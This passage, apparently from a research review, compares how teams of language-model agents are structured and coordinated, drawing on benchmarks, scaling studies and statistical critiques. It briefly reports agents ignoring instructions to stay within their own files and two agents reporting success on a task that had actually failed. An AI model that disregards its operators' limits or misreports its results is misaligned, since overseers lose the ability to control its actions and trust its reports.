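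Version checks probably add less overhead in ordinary work than these results suggest, because conflicts are rarer. In Khan's experiments, a version-checking method added about 8% to token use on one workload and made no clear difference on the others, while locks multiplied token use by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A retry in Khan's design repeats a single step of reading, generating and writing, whereas Lyu and colleagues restarted the whole task, which may explain much of the gap.

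It is unclear how often agents act on stale information in everyday use. In Khan's sessions the rate was 1%, 35% or 100% depending on the workload, but Khan had designed the 1% and 100% workloads to produce extreme rates. Lyu and colleagues cite an audit of more than 200 team runs that attributes over a third of failures to misalignment between agents. Khan argues that such audits mostly capture misunderstandings that don't come from stale information, because current benchmarks rarely make agents compete for shared state.

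### Why separate files are not enough

A simple way to stop agents from overwriting each other's work is to give each agent its own files. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists this among its recommended patterns. However, an agent can still act on information that another agent's changes have made outdated.

In Khan's travel example, a flight agent reads that the trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds drafting the booking. Meanwhile the user, acting through another agent, moves the trip to 21 June, but the flight agent still books 14 June. The two agents wrote to different records, so a rule about ownership would have allowed both writes. Giving the flight agent a snapshot, a consistent copy of all the facts at one moment, wouldn't help either, because the snapshot would also contain the old date. The software has to check at the time of booking that the date the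 agent read is still current.

Lyu and colleagues recorded a similar failure on a live cluster. One agent had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of a program, while another had to set up a trial copy of one of those services. The second agent read the service's version before the repair, and the first had listed the faulty services before the trial copy existed. The trial copy was therefore left with the faulty version, though both agents reported success. Taking turns avoids this, but it took 50.2 seconds, compared with 31.8 for the uncoordinated run. Locks took 53.1 seconds, and the version check with a restart took 63.7. With notify and repair, the second agent corrected its one wrong setting, and the run finished in 32.8 seconds.

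### Experiments with coding teams

Khatua and colleagues built 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to the same code. The features are compatible, but they usually touch the same lines, and the human-written reference solutions conflict in 77.3% of tasks. The agents work on separate copies and can message each other at any time. A pair succeeds if the merged code passes the tests for both features. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features alone. In a smaller trial on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

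Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts but didn't significantly raise the success rate. Pairs that began by sharing a plan had conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for the rest. The agents could agree on who would edit which lines, but often failed to settle what the code should do. In 42% of the 50 failures that Khatua and colleagues reviewed by hand, one agent had clearly announced its work and the other carried on as though that work didn't exist. Keeping state in the message history has this weakness, and it was worse here because neither agent could check the other's files.

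Later results suggest that the gap can be closed. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, built a team whose members propose working rules, such as requiring a review before anyone changes a shared interface, and whose software enforces those rules. On 47 CooperBench tasks run with the same model, a single agent solved 26 and a Relic pair solved 28, while the benchmark's ordinary pairs did worse than the single agent. The two-task lead could easily be chance, but the Relic pair at least kept up with the single agent. Du and colleagues also ran Relic on the full benchmark, excluding 183 tasks as broken, and it solved 371 of the remaining 469. If they are right about the broken tasks, the original success rates are too low in absolute terms for both single agents and pairs.

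The teams in CooperBench had no coordinator, so their results can't separate the effect of lacking a leader from the effect of working on separate copies. Liu and colleagues kept a manager in both of their team designs and changed how the engineers shared files. In STORM, every file has a version number. When an engineer tries to save an edit, the software checks whether any file the engineer has read has since changed. If so, it rejects the edit and returns the current contents, with a list of what changed. Engineers also leave comments in the code explaining what each part is for, and only the manager can commit finished work. The table gives the average share of tests passed on 16 Python libraries that the agents had to complete, with up to four engineers per team.

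| Model | Single agent | Manager, separate copies | Manager, shared files with version checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |

The shared files beat separate copies by 13 to 19 points with all three models. When STORM rejects an edit, the engineer loses that edit instead of a whole task, which may be why version checks worked so much better here than in the server experiment. With Sonnet, Liu and colleagues also tried prompting engineers to stay within their own files. The engineers often ignored the instruction, and the score was 65.4%, about the same as with separate copies.

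The advantage over a single agent is less certain. STORM passed more tests in total with every model because it did better on the largest libraries, but its average was higher only with Sonnet. It could also take far more steps (80 for each engineer and 50 for the manager) than the single agent (100).

Cho and Lee compared shared and separate files in teams without a manager. Two Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents had ten minutes to build a financial ledger of at least 15 files, and the same model graded the result from 0 to 1 using a fixed rubric. Pairs with separate copies averaged 0.456, a single agent 0.544 and pairs with shared files 0.575. Adding instructions to cooperate raised the shared-file score to 0.588, and adding tools to claim files and post updates raised it to 0.669. The difference between this full system and separate copies is unlikely to be due to chance, but the effect of the tools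 alone is uncertain because each condition had only 7 to 14 runs. When both agents had written a file of the same name in their separate copies, the program kept the newer one and discarded the other, so the result provides little evidence about more careful merging.

AgentRoom's claims are advisory, because an agent can still write to a file it hasn't claimed. But the software refuses a second claim on the same file, which free-text messages can't do. When Cho and Lee had agents announce their claims in a chat instead, one of two runs failed because both agents claimed files at the same moment and neither noticed. All seven runs with enforced claims succeeded, but two chat runs are too few to estimate a failure rate.

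Pugachev tested reconciled copies in 600 runs, with 50 sequential and 50 parallel runs on each of six small web-programming tasks. One agent wrote an outline, then up to five others claimed and filled in the parts. Every run ended with identical copies and no failed merges. Parallel runs took 13.1% longer on average. They took 21.1% less time on a tic-tac-toe game but 39.4% more on an algorithm visualiser. On the three tasks that slowed down, parallel agents wrote 82% to 189% more code, which may explain the extra time better than coordination does.

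Identical copies could still contain duplicate declarations or mismatched types. Pugachev reports such conflicts at a rate of 5 to 10%, based on an inspection of 60 runs, but in the same paper gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. These figures can't all describe the same thing, so the real rate is unknown.

Ordinary merging has the same blind spot. In *AgenticFlict*, a dataset cited by *ATM* (2026), 27.67% of more than 107,000 simulated merges of changes written by coding agents had textual conflicts. Those conflicts are visible, but in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) looked for changes that merge cleanly and pass their tests separately but fail together. They built tasks in which one change altered a function that the other agent's code relied on, and 105 of 108 runs failed in this way. When the other agent received an accurate message about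 the completed change, 82% of runs avoided the failure. They did not test messages about unfinished work, which a real teammate would often have to send.

They also paired past changes to Django, a web framework, and had agents redo both changes in each pair independently. Only 1 of 834 runs failed after merging. Human developers had already reviewed the original changes and made them compatible, so the failure rate may be far higher for new work by agents that can't see one another's changes.

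## Which structure solves more tasks on the same budget?

The experiments on shared and separate files changed a team's tools along with its structure, and some let a team take more steps than a single agent. Kim and colleagues tried to keep the tools and the number of steps equal in an unusually large study, first published in December 2025 and revised in April 2026.

### The tasks and the budget

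The first version combined nine models, five structures and four benchmarks, giving 180 configurations. The revision added two programming benchmarks and 80 configurations. The strongest models in the original set were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Each team had three workers, and the centralised and hybrid teams also had a coordinator.

| Benchmark | What the agents do | Tasks |
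|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Answer an entry-level analyst's questions about companies | 50 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Find answers spread over several websites | 100 |
| WorkBench | Carry out office jobs with email, calendar and customer records | 100 |
| PlanCraft | Craft objects in the game Minecraft | 100 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported problems in real software | 20 |
| Terminal-Bench | Complete jobs on a computer's command line | 20 |

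Kim and colleagues say they matched the budgets at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but their efficiency figures imply that teams used more tokens than single agents. Single agents and centralised teams solved almost the same share of tasks (46.6% and 46.3%), but single agents scored 67.7 for success per 1,000 tokens and centralised teams only 21.5, so the centralised teams must have used about three times as many tokens. Kim and colleagues probably matched the token limit, with single agents often stopping well below it. If so, the comparison somewhat favours the teams.

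### Results by structure and by task

| Structure | Tasks solved | Extra turns compared with one agent | Success per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 0% | 67.7 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 58% | 42.4 |
| Peer-to-peer | 47.7% | 263% | 23.9 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 285% | 21.5 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 13.6 |

All the structures except the independent teams are within 2.5 points of one another. A designer choosing based on these figures alone would pick the single agent because it is by far the cheapest. The revision presents the same averages as covering all 260 configurations, but the single-agent figure is exactly the mean of the four original benchmarks, so the programming tasks don't seem to be included.

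The results for individual benchmarks differ much more. In the next table, the first three figures for independent teams are calculated from the percentage changes that Kim and colleagues report. The last two rows are averages over the nine models in their results.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Peer-to-peer | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | 55% | 60.9% | 63.1% |
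| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | 21% | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| WorkBench | 62.9% | 56% | 66.4% | 62.1% |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 33.2% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52% | 44% | 49% | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34% | 35% | 32% | 28% |

Centralised teams scored 80.8% higher than the single agent on financial analysis, a rise of 28 points. On crafting, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, from 39% worse for hybrid teams to 70% worse for independent ones. On the other four benchmarks, the best team was at most about 3.5 points ahead, and on SWE-bench Verified no team matched the single agent on average.

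A designer could also try to save money by using a weaker model for part of the team. Kim and colleagues tested 13 such mixtures on BrowseComp-Plus. The seven centralised mixtures averaged 12.6 points below a team that used only the stronger model, while the six peer-to-peer mixtures averaged 2 points above it. One centralised mixture, a GPT-5 coordinator with GPT-5 nano workers, answered 19% of questions, compared with 34% for an all-GPT-5 team. These comparisons are rough, because the paper reports 32% in one place and 43% in another for an all-Claude Sonnet 4.5 centralised team. That gap is larger than most of the differences between structures on this benchmark.

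### Why financial analysis gains and crafting loses

A question about a company's performance is easy to split among workers. One can examine the company's revenue, another its costs, and a third its competitors, and none needs the others' results to begin. The coordinator then compares the findings and writes the answer.

Kim and colleagues looked in the agents' records for signs that messages between agents helped. They sampled ten lines of reasoning from the agents' position before coordination and ten from afterwards, and estimated how much the uncertainty about success had fallen:

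information gain = ½ × log(variance before ÷ variance after)

A gain of one bit means the variance fell to a quarter. In financial analysis, successful runs gained 1.4 bits on average and failed runs 0.4. Information gain also correlated with a larger advantage for teams in this domain (0.71), but only weakly in crafting (0.18, not statistically significant). The correlation doesn't establish that the messages caused the success, since agents that have found the right answer would probably also be more certain of it.

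Independent teams, whose members exchange no messages, raised the finance score from 34.9% to about 55%, which is roughly 70% of the gain that centralised teams made. Most of the centralised teams' gain therefore seems to come from having three agents research the question, and a smaller part from the coordinator. The grading may also have helped, because graders compare finance answers with a rubric written by experts, and three reports joined together may cover more of its points than one. WorkBench requires an exact match with the expected tool calls, so extra material from a second or third agent is more likely to hurt, and independent teams did worse than single agents there.

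In crafting, each step uses up the product of the one before. To make a ladder, an agent turns logs into planks, planks into sticks and sticks into the ladder. If one agent plans to use planks that another has already turned into sticks, its plan fails. Three agents can do little in parallel, and each must track an inventory that the others are changing.

Kim and colleagues argue that messages take tokens away from reasoning, because a crafting agent already uses most of its tokens to check constraints and track the inventory. That may be true of the teams that communicate, but it can't explain why the independent teams, which sent no messages, lost the most. A likelier cause is that each team member received fewer steps than a single agent, so that the totals would match. On a task that one agent has to carry through from beginning to end, a worker with a third of the steps may run out.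 The loss of 39% to 70% therefore combines the effects of coordination and of dividing a small budget, and a larger budget might shrink it considerably.

It is hard to predict which tasks will split well. Kim and colleagues give each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1 and suggest that teams help below about 0.40. Yet financial analysis, which had the largest gain, scores 0.407, and crafting, which had the largest losses, scores 0.419. Teams brought no average gain on SWE-bench Verified, although it scores only 0.255. The score also takes into account how much performance fell when teams attempted the benchmark, so using it to explain their performance is partly circular. Kim and colleagues also argue that teams help when a task divides into parts that agents can do in parallel. This explanation is more convincing, but it rests mainly on a contrast between two benchmarks, and they have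 no separate measure of how well a task divides.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also report that teams stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. The reasoning is that a strong single agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix, while the coordination overhead stays the same.

They derive the figure from an equation fitted to all their results. In the first version, three terms contain the number of agents, and the calculation uses two of them. Together, these two make the effect of adding agents proportional to

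0.063 − 0.408 × *s*

where *s* is the single-agent score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at *s* = 0.154. Kim and colleagues convert this to a success rate of about 45%. However, the average single-agent score was 46.6%, so a point slightly above the average should convert to a figure somewhat higher than that. The calculation also leaves out the third term, which multiplies the number of agents by the similarity of their outputs, and it holds fixed the overhead and other quantities that change as a team grows. At best, it locates the threshold somewhere near half.

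Of the four original benchmarks, only financial analysis and crafting fit the rule well. On WorkBench, single agents solved 62.9% of the tasks, well above the threshold, but peer-to-peer teams did slightly better. On BrowseComp-Plus, single agents solved only 31.8%, yet teams gained little or nothing.

The two programming benchmarks offer better support. Kim and colleagues say that the rule held in 94% of the combinations of model and benchmark. In 17 of the 18 combinations in their table, at least one kind of team beat the single agent if the single agent scored below 45%, and no team beat it if it scored 45% or more. The exception was GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, where the single agent solved 65% of the tasks and the peer-to-peer team solved 70%, a difference of one task out of 20.

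The rule's claim about weak single agents can easily hold by luck, because the best of four noisy team scores will often be higher than a single low score. Comparing the single agent with the average of the four teams is a stricter test. In the nine combinations where the single agent scored below 45%, the team average was higher six times, and the mean gain was about 7 points. In the nine where it scored 45% or above, the team average was lower every time, by a mean of about 14 points. Both figures are probably exaggerated, since an agent that was lucky on 20 tasks will tend to look better than its teams. The 95% confidence interval for one of these scores typically extends 20 points either side. Even so, nine losses out of nine are hard to explain by luck alone.

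Three later models each attempted 100 BrowseComp-Plus tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 45% alone and 48% in its best team. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer alone, 36% and 34%, and each gained 14 percentage points in its best team. These results fit the threshold, but three models can't establish where it lies.

The statistical support for the threshold is weaker than the paper suggests. The equation has 19 coefficients, so some would probably look significant by chance. The revision accounts for this with the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when researchers test many hypotheses. Results from the same benchmark also tend to be similar, so 260 configurations on six benchmarks provide much less information than 260 unrelated experiments. Kim and colleagues account for this separately, with cluster-robust standard errors. The table shows the resulting p-values; those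 below 0.05 count as significant.

| Term in the equation | No correction | Correcting for 19 tests | Correcting for six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent score | 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| Number of tools | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | 0.172 |
| Efficiency × number of tools | 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.205 |
| Single-agent score × number of agents | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.105 |

Only the single-agent score passes both tests. This means just that success depends on how well a single agent does at the same task, though Kim and colleagues present it as confirmation that teams stop helping strong agents. In the first version, the score's coefficient was positive, as expected if easy tasks are easy for teams too. The threshold depends on the last row, which passes neither test.

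The claim that teams do especially badly on tasks with many tools has a similar problem. The term behind it, in the third row, passes one correction and fails the other. The first version illustrated the claim by multiplying out this term for a task with 16 tools, and got a penalty of 2.46 for a single agent and 0.39 for a hybrid team, which taken at face value would favour the team. Peer-to-peer teams also did better than single agents on WorkBench, the benchmark with 16 tools.

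### Can an equation choose the structure?

Kim and colleagues wanted to help designers predict which structure would work best before building it. Their equation predicts the success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and the single-agent score. It also includes measurements of coordination, such as overhead, and nine terms that each multiply two of these quantities together.

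They judge the predictions by R-squared:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors ÷ sum of squared differences from the average score)

Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. They use cross-validation to test the equation on results it wasn't fitted to: they fit it to four fifths of the configurations, predict the other fifth, and repeat until they have predicted every configuration once. The revised equation scores 0.373, so its root-mean-square error is still about 79% of the error from guessing the average.

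| | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 180 | 260 |
| Benchmarks | 4 | 6 |
| Cross-validated R² of the full equation | 0.513 | 0.373 |
| The same, using only model ability, tools and number of agents | 0.283 | 0.360 |
| Prediction for a benchmark left out of the fitting | R² of 0.89 | Difficult for absolute scores |
| Correct choice of structure | 87% | 87%, within known benchmarks |

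The fourth row of the table is the most damaging for the equation. The extra terms, which include all the coordination measurements, raised R² substantially in the first version but add just 0.013 in the revision. The revision also gives each coordination measurement a single value per structure and uses it on every benchmark, so the equation can't account for a structure that coordinates more smoothly on one task than on another. Measuring the models' ability by their average single-agent score on the six benchmarks instead raises R² to 0.413, but that average uses some of the results the equation is supposed to predict.

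The first version's figure of 0.89 was implausible because it meant that the equation predicted scores on an unfamiliar benchmark much better than scores for new configurations on familiar ones. That version also called the equation universal. The revision is more cautious and says that absolute scores on an unfamiliar benchmark are hard to predict.

The equation can choose the right structure 87% of the time despite predicting scores so poorly, because it only has to put the structures in the right order. Suppose it predicts 50% for a single agent and 40% for a team, and the real scores are 75% and 60%. The predictions are 25 and 20 points too low, but the choice is correct. Errors that affect all five structures equally, such as misjudging how hard a benchmark is, lower R² without changing the choice.

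But 87% is less impressive than it sounds. In a January 2026 summary for Google Research, Kim and colleagues said the equation finds the best structure for 87% of "unseen tasks", but they make clear in the revised paper that the test used new configurations on benchmarks already in the data. On crafting, single agents are far ahead on average, so anyone who had seen the results for other models would pick a single agent for the next one too. Kim and colleagues compare their equation with random choice, which is right 20% of the time, and with a version that uses only the model's ability, which is right 54% of the time. A tougher comparison would be picking whichever structure did best on the same benchmark with other models.

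The three later models on BrowseComp-Plus were a harder test of the equation. All three have the same score on the general-ability index that the equation uses, so its predictions for them are identical.

| | Single agent | Independent | Peer-to-peer | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted for all three | 52.1% | 41.3% | 49.6% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% | 48% | 39% |
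| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 40% | 50% | 44% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 36% | 40% | 48% | 40% |

The equation ranked the hybrid structure first each time, but another structure always scored higher. A designer who followed it would have scored 6 to 9 points below the best structure and had the highest overhead. The 15 predictions were fairly accurate, with an average error of 7.7 points, but they still led to bad choices. When several structures score within a few points of one another, even small errors can change which ranks first.

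Independent teams also beat single agents with both Gemini models, although they had done 35% worse than single agents on the same benchmark in the main experiment. Kim and colleagues suggest that differences between model families may explain this, so a ranking of structures measured with one model may not hold for another.

### A vote against a leader's decision

These teams had at most one layer of coordinators. *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2025) tested teams with more than one layer, using questions that agents could answer without tools. Two of the four question sets covered common sense and multi-step reasoning, one covered social situations, and one required agents to recognise implicit hate speech. The study used four small open models, each with seven to eight billion parameters.

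The flat teams had three, five or seven agents. The agents answered separately, read one another's answers, revised their own over two to four rounds and then voted. The hierarchical teams had either a leader with three subordinates (a centralised team in this report's terms) or a leader with two managers and four subordinates. The leader told the others how to approach the question, for instance by looking for counterexamples, made the final decision and could overrule the majority.

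Flat teams were more accurate in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. The size of their lead is uncertain because the accuracy scores in Muralidharan and colleagues' paper imply an average of about 8 points, while the paper's statistical test gives 5.3. On the social questions, the scores imply a lead of 9.5 points, but the test gives 0.9. The difference was statistically significant for the questions on common sense and multi-step reasoning, but not for the other two sets.

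Muralidharan and colleagues suggest that messages lose detail as they pass through the layers of a hierarchy, but the decision rule could explain the result just as well. A vote among five agents cancels some individual mistakes, whereas a leader who misjudges a question can overrule three correct subordinates. Leaders running on models this small may well judge poorly, as the GPT-5.4-mini leaders did when they sent workers to collect things they lacked the tools for. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by keeping the hierarchy's channels and letting its members vote.

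Flat teams were also better on only some of the tasks that Kim and colleagues used. Their peer-to-peer teams, which voted too, did better than centralised ones on web research, office work and crafting, but slightly worse on financial analysis. Voting can select the best of several complete answers, but it can't combine one agent's work on revenue with another's on costs.

### Newer models and larger budgets

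An average of 4,800 tokens is very little for a current agent, and an extra message takes up a much smaller share of a large budget. In *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), the AI evaluation company Vals AI tested two more recent models, GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on a programming benchmark called Vibe Code Bench. It ran each model alone and as a team, at medium and at maximum reasoning effort. In each team, a lead agent could create subagents, give them parts of the job and assemble their work.

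The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents. The difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons, which used GPT 6 Sol at medium effort. Vals AI concludes that a team can improve performance, but that a designer should also consider paying for more reasoning effort from a single agent. On a fixed budget, the relevant comparison is between a team and a single agent with more reasoning effort.

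Designers can achieve larger gains by adapting the organisation to the task. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions. Independent agents solved 35% of them, a team of four solved 57%, and a phased organisation solved 78%.

Teams that discuss their ideas from the start tend to settle early on one line of reasoning, which Lattimer and colleagues call an idea basin, and stay with it even when it leads nowhere. To address this, their phased system first explores alternative approaches and then has a team check each promising answer. The agents can therefore follow different ideas during the search but still catch one another's mistakes before the system accepts a proof. None of the five structures that Kim and colleagues compared changes its communication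 pattern between phases.

If each problem counts once, the independent agents solved 8 problems, the ordinary team 13 and the phased organisation 18. The phased organisation's lead of five over the ordinary team is small and could be partly due to chance. Its lead of ten over the independent agents is harder to attribute to chance. However, exploring several approaches and assigning a team to check each candidate takes extra computation. How much of the gain comes from the organisation depends on how well the independent agents would do with the same number of tokens, for example by making more attempts and selecting the best.

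In a second experiment, in an environment called ProgramLab, Lattimer and colleagues changed only whether the same ten agents worked as one group or as several separate teams. The better arrangement depended on the task and led by up to 13 points. Because the number of agents stayed the same, this comparison isolates the effect of structure better than the one on mathematics problems.

The best arrangement can also depend on whom the agents work for. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of users who shared something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. They compared one agent serving the whole group with a team in which each user had their own agent. The single agent produced better results for the group in all four environments, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. Unlike the agents in most of the teams described so far,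 these agents represented people with different wishes, so reaching agreement was part of the task.

No single remedy worked everywhere. When agents shared a budget, Paliskara and colleagues improved the results by appointing a leader and stating the priorities clearly. For the food orders, they made the software block agents from ordering until they had read their messages. This fixed more of the failed orders than rerunning them did.

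## What happens as more agents are added?

Most of the teams compared so far had three or four agents, too few to show how a structure performs as a team grows. The factor that limits a team's size depends on what each agent has to read.

In a star, the limit is the coordinator's context. If the context holds *C* tokens and every worker sends a report of *m* tokens in each of *r* rounds, the coordinator can keep the reports of at most

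n = C ÷ (r × m)

workers. With a context of 200,000 tokens, 1,000-token reports and five rounds, that is 40 workers. A tree in which every coordinator has 40 agents below it could in principle have 1,600 workers under two layers of coordinators, provided the summaries keep what matters.

In a peer-to-peer team, connecting every agent to every other multiplies the messages each agent must read, while a sparse network needs more rounds to spread information.

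Independent teams avoid these problems, but they may stop finding new information as they grow. If ten agents use the same model and sources, the tenth will probably repeat much of what the others have found.

### Can a network of agents organise itself?

*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests coordination on networks of any size, using five tasks from the theory of distributed computing. The agents have no tools and no work outside these tasks. Each knows the task, the size of the network and the names of its neighbours, and can send messages only to those neighbours. All agents write at the same time in each round, so a reply arrives at least one round later. After a fixed number of rounds, each agent gives its final answer.

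| Task | What the agents must do | A similar problem in a working team |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring | Each joins a group that none of its neighbours has joined | Giving neighbouring agents different roles |
| Matching | Form pairs until no two neighbours are both unpaired | Assigning partners |
| Vertex cover | Choose coordinators so that every channel has one at an end, with none to spare | Placing monitors |
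| Leader election | Exactly one agent declares itself leader | Choosing a planner |
| Consensus | All choose the same value, 0 or 1 | Agreeing on a plan |

Agents can solve the first three tasks mostly by coordinating with their neighbors. The theoretical minimum number of rounds that Grötschla and colleagues list for these tasks hardly grows with the network. It follows log\* *n*, the number of times one must take a logarithm, starting from the number of agents *n*, to reach 1 or less. With base-two logarithms, that is 4 for 100 agents and 5 for a million.

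Leader election and consensus need information from the whole network, so the minimum number of rounds grows with the network's diameter, *D*, which is the number of hops between the two most distant agents. The benchmark allows 2*D* + 1 rounds for these two tasks. A proposal takes *D* rounds to reach the farthest agent and an answer takes *D* rounds to return, leaving one spare round. A chain of 16 agents has a diameter of 15, so it gets 31 rounds, while a fully connected team has a diameter of 1 and gets 3.

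This is enough time for agents that already know what to do, but these agents also have to agree on a procedure. In the transcripts, some teams chose a strategy too late to carry it out, and in other teams agents followed their own strategy without telling their neighbours. Agents also tended to believe their neighbours, even when the neighbours were wrong about the shape of the network, though they sometimes helped neighbours settle a conflict.

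The main test used 27 networks of three kinds, each with 4, 8 or 16 agents. Small-world networks combine tight clusters with short paths. Scale-free networks have a few hubs with many channels. Delaunay networks link agents that are close together on a flat map. An attempt succeeded only if the whole network got the task right. The table gives success rates for four of the ten models, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

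| Model | Colouring | Matching | Vertex cover | Leader election | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 75% | 73% | 89% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 55% | 40% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 36% | 16% | 69% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14% | 18% | 8% | 19% | 69% |

Consensus was the easiest task even though it involves the whole network, perhaps partly because the agents are copies of one model. If they all lean towards choosing 1, they agree before sending a message. This similarity makes it harder to elect a leader or choose different groups, because the agents have to find a way to differ.

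Grötschla and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 81 larger networks. Success fell steadily as the networks grew from 20 agents to 100, where it was close to zero on all five tasks.

Some of this fall comes from the scoring, which counts a network as right only if every agent is right. Suppose each agent independently gets its part right 98% of the time. A network of 4 would then be right in 92% of attempts, a network of 16 in 72%, and a network of 100 in only 13%. In many real jobs, a team with 98 correct parts out of 100 would have done well, and a designer would appoint a leader instead of asking 100 agents to elect one.

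### The same tasks on different structures

Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Understanding Multi-Agent LLM Frameworks*, used these tasks to compare communication structures. In their benchmark, MAFBench, they kept the model and prompts the same and changed only which agents could exchange messages. They tested the three kinds of network in AgentsNet, plus a chain, a tree and a fully connected network, with 4, 8, 16, 50 and 100 agents, and ran each configuration once.

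They again set the limit at 2*D* + 1 rounds and left out runs that would exceed 40. A chain of 50 agents would need 99 rounds and a chain of 100 would need 199, so neither appears in the results. The table shows the consensus task with 100 agents.

| Structure | Consensus | Rounds | Tokens | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full connection | Reached | 3 | 2.6 million | 922 seconds |
| Scale-free | Failed | 11 | 5.7 million | 733 seconds |
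| Tree | Failed | 15 | 8.3 million | 959 seconds |
| Small-world | Failed | 15 | 10.7 million | 1,010 seconds |
| Delaunay | Failed | 19 | 18.3 million | 1,400 seconds |
| Chain | Not run | Over 40 | | |

Only fully connected agents reached consensus at every team size. Four agents in the small-world network also reached consensus, but their three-round limit implies a network diameter of one, so they were fully connected too.

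The paper labels the third column "rounds to converge", but the figures match the round limit, even for runs that failed. The chain, for example, is listed at 7, 15 and 31 rounds for 4, 8 and 16 agents. The column therefore shows how many rounds the agents were allowed, not how many they took to agree.

Full connection used the fewest tokens, although it had 4,950 channels. It needed only three rounds, whereas agents on the Delaunay network kept rereading a growing history for 19. The messages must also have been very short, since the agents only had to agree on a 0 or a 1. If all 100 agents wrote to one another in every round, writing and reading each message took fewer than 90 tokens combined, on average. If a research team's agents exchanged 1,000-token reports instead, full connection would probably use by far the most tokens.

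In the AgentsNet results, success at consensus ranged from 67% to 100% depending on the model, and success at leader election from 19% to 100%, on the same three kinds of network, with the same limit on rounds and up to 16 agents. This makes it hard to accept Orogat and colleagues' conclusion that topology governs coordination and the agents' intelligence does not. A single failed run with 8 or 16 agents may reflect the model, or luck, more than the network.

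The experiment also provides little evidence about coordinators. It used full connection in place of a central hub, on the reasoning that a hub lets every agent see what the others have sent. But a real hub could settle the consensus task by picking a value and announcing it. It would also have to read every worker's messages, and no agent in these runs had that job.

Sparse networks did much better on the local tasks. These are the scores with 100 agents, where 1 is perfect.

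| Structure | Colouring | Matching | Vertex cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Small-world | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Tree | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Delaunay | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

Each score comes from one run, so a score such as 0.98 must include partial credit. It is therefore compatible with the near-zero success rates in AgentsNet, where a single clash between neighbours counted as failure. The zero for matching is doubtful because that run has exactly the same token count and runtime as the consensus run on the Delaunay network, so one of the two entries may be a copying mistake.

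With 50 agents, the fully connected network scored 0.24 at matching, compared with 0.68 for the scale-free network. The fully connected agents had only three rounds, although Orogat and colleagues say that local tasks get at least eight. The low score may therefore be due as much to too few rounds as to confusion over 49 possible partners.

*MACRO-LLM* (2026) tests a task closer to a practical job, a simulated platoon of vehicles in which each agent sees only part of the situation. It reports that fleets of 8, 16, 24 and 32 all settled into the target state within 40 seconds. The average error fell from 1.237 with 8 agents to 0.728 with 32, but only because a larger fleet contains more vehicles that have already settled. The spread rose slightly, from 0.409 to 0.433, because adjustments take longer to pass down a longer line.

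### From a thousand agents to the search for a law

The largest early experiment predates these benchmarks. In *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Qian, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran teams of more than a thousand agents on a system called MacNet. Its networks are directed and acyclic, meaning every channel has a direction and no path leads back to its start. According to *G-Memory* (2025), which used a five-agent version for comparison, MacNet has no central agent. Between one agent and the next, an extra "edge agent" reads the first one's output and turns it into instructions for the second.

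Qian and colleagues reported that quality follows a logistic curve as the team grows:

quality = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

*x* measures team size, *L* is the ceiling on quality, *k* sets how steep the curve is, and *x₀* is the point where quality rises fastest. Quality rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. Qian and colleagues suggest that a larger team considers more aspects of a product as its members reflect on and refine it. Irregular networks did better than regular ones.

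MacNet's result with a thousand agents is compatible with the failures at 100 in AgentsNet because the two tasks differ in whether errors can be corrected. MacNet's agents improve a product as it moves through the network, so a later agent can repair a poor edit. In AgentsNet, a wrong answer from any agent makes the whole result fail.

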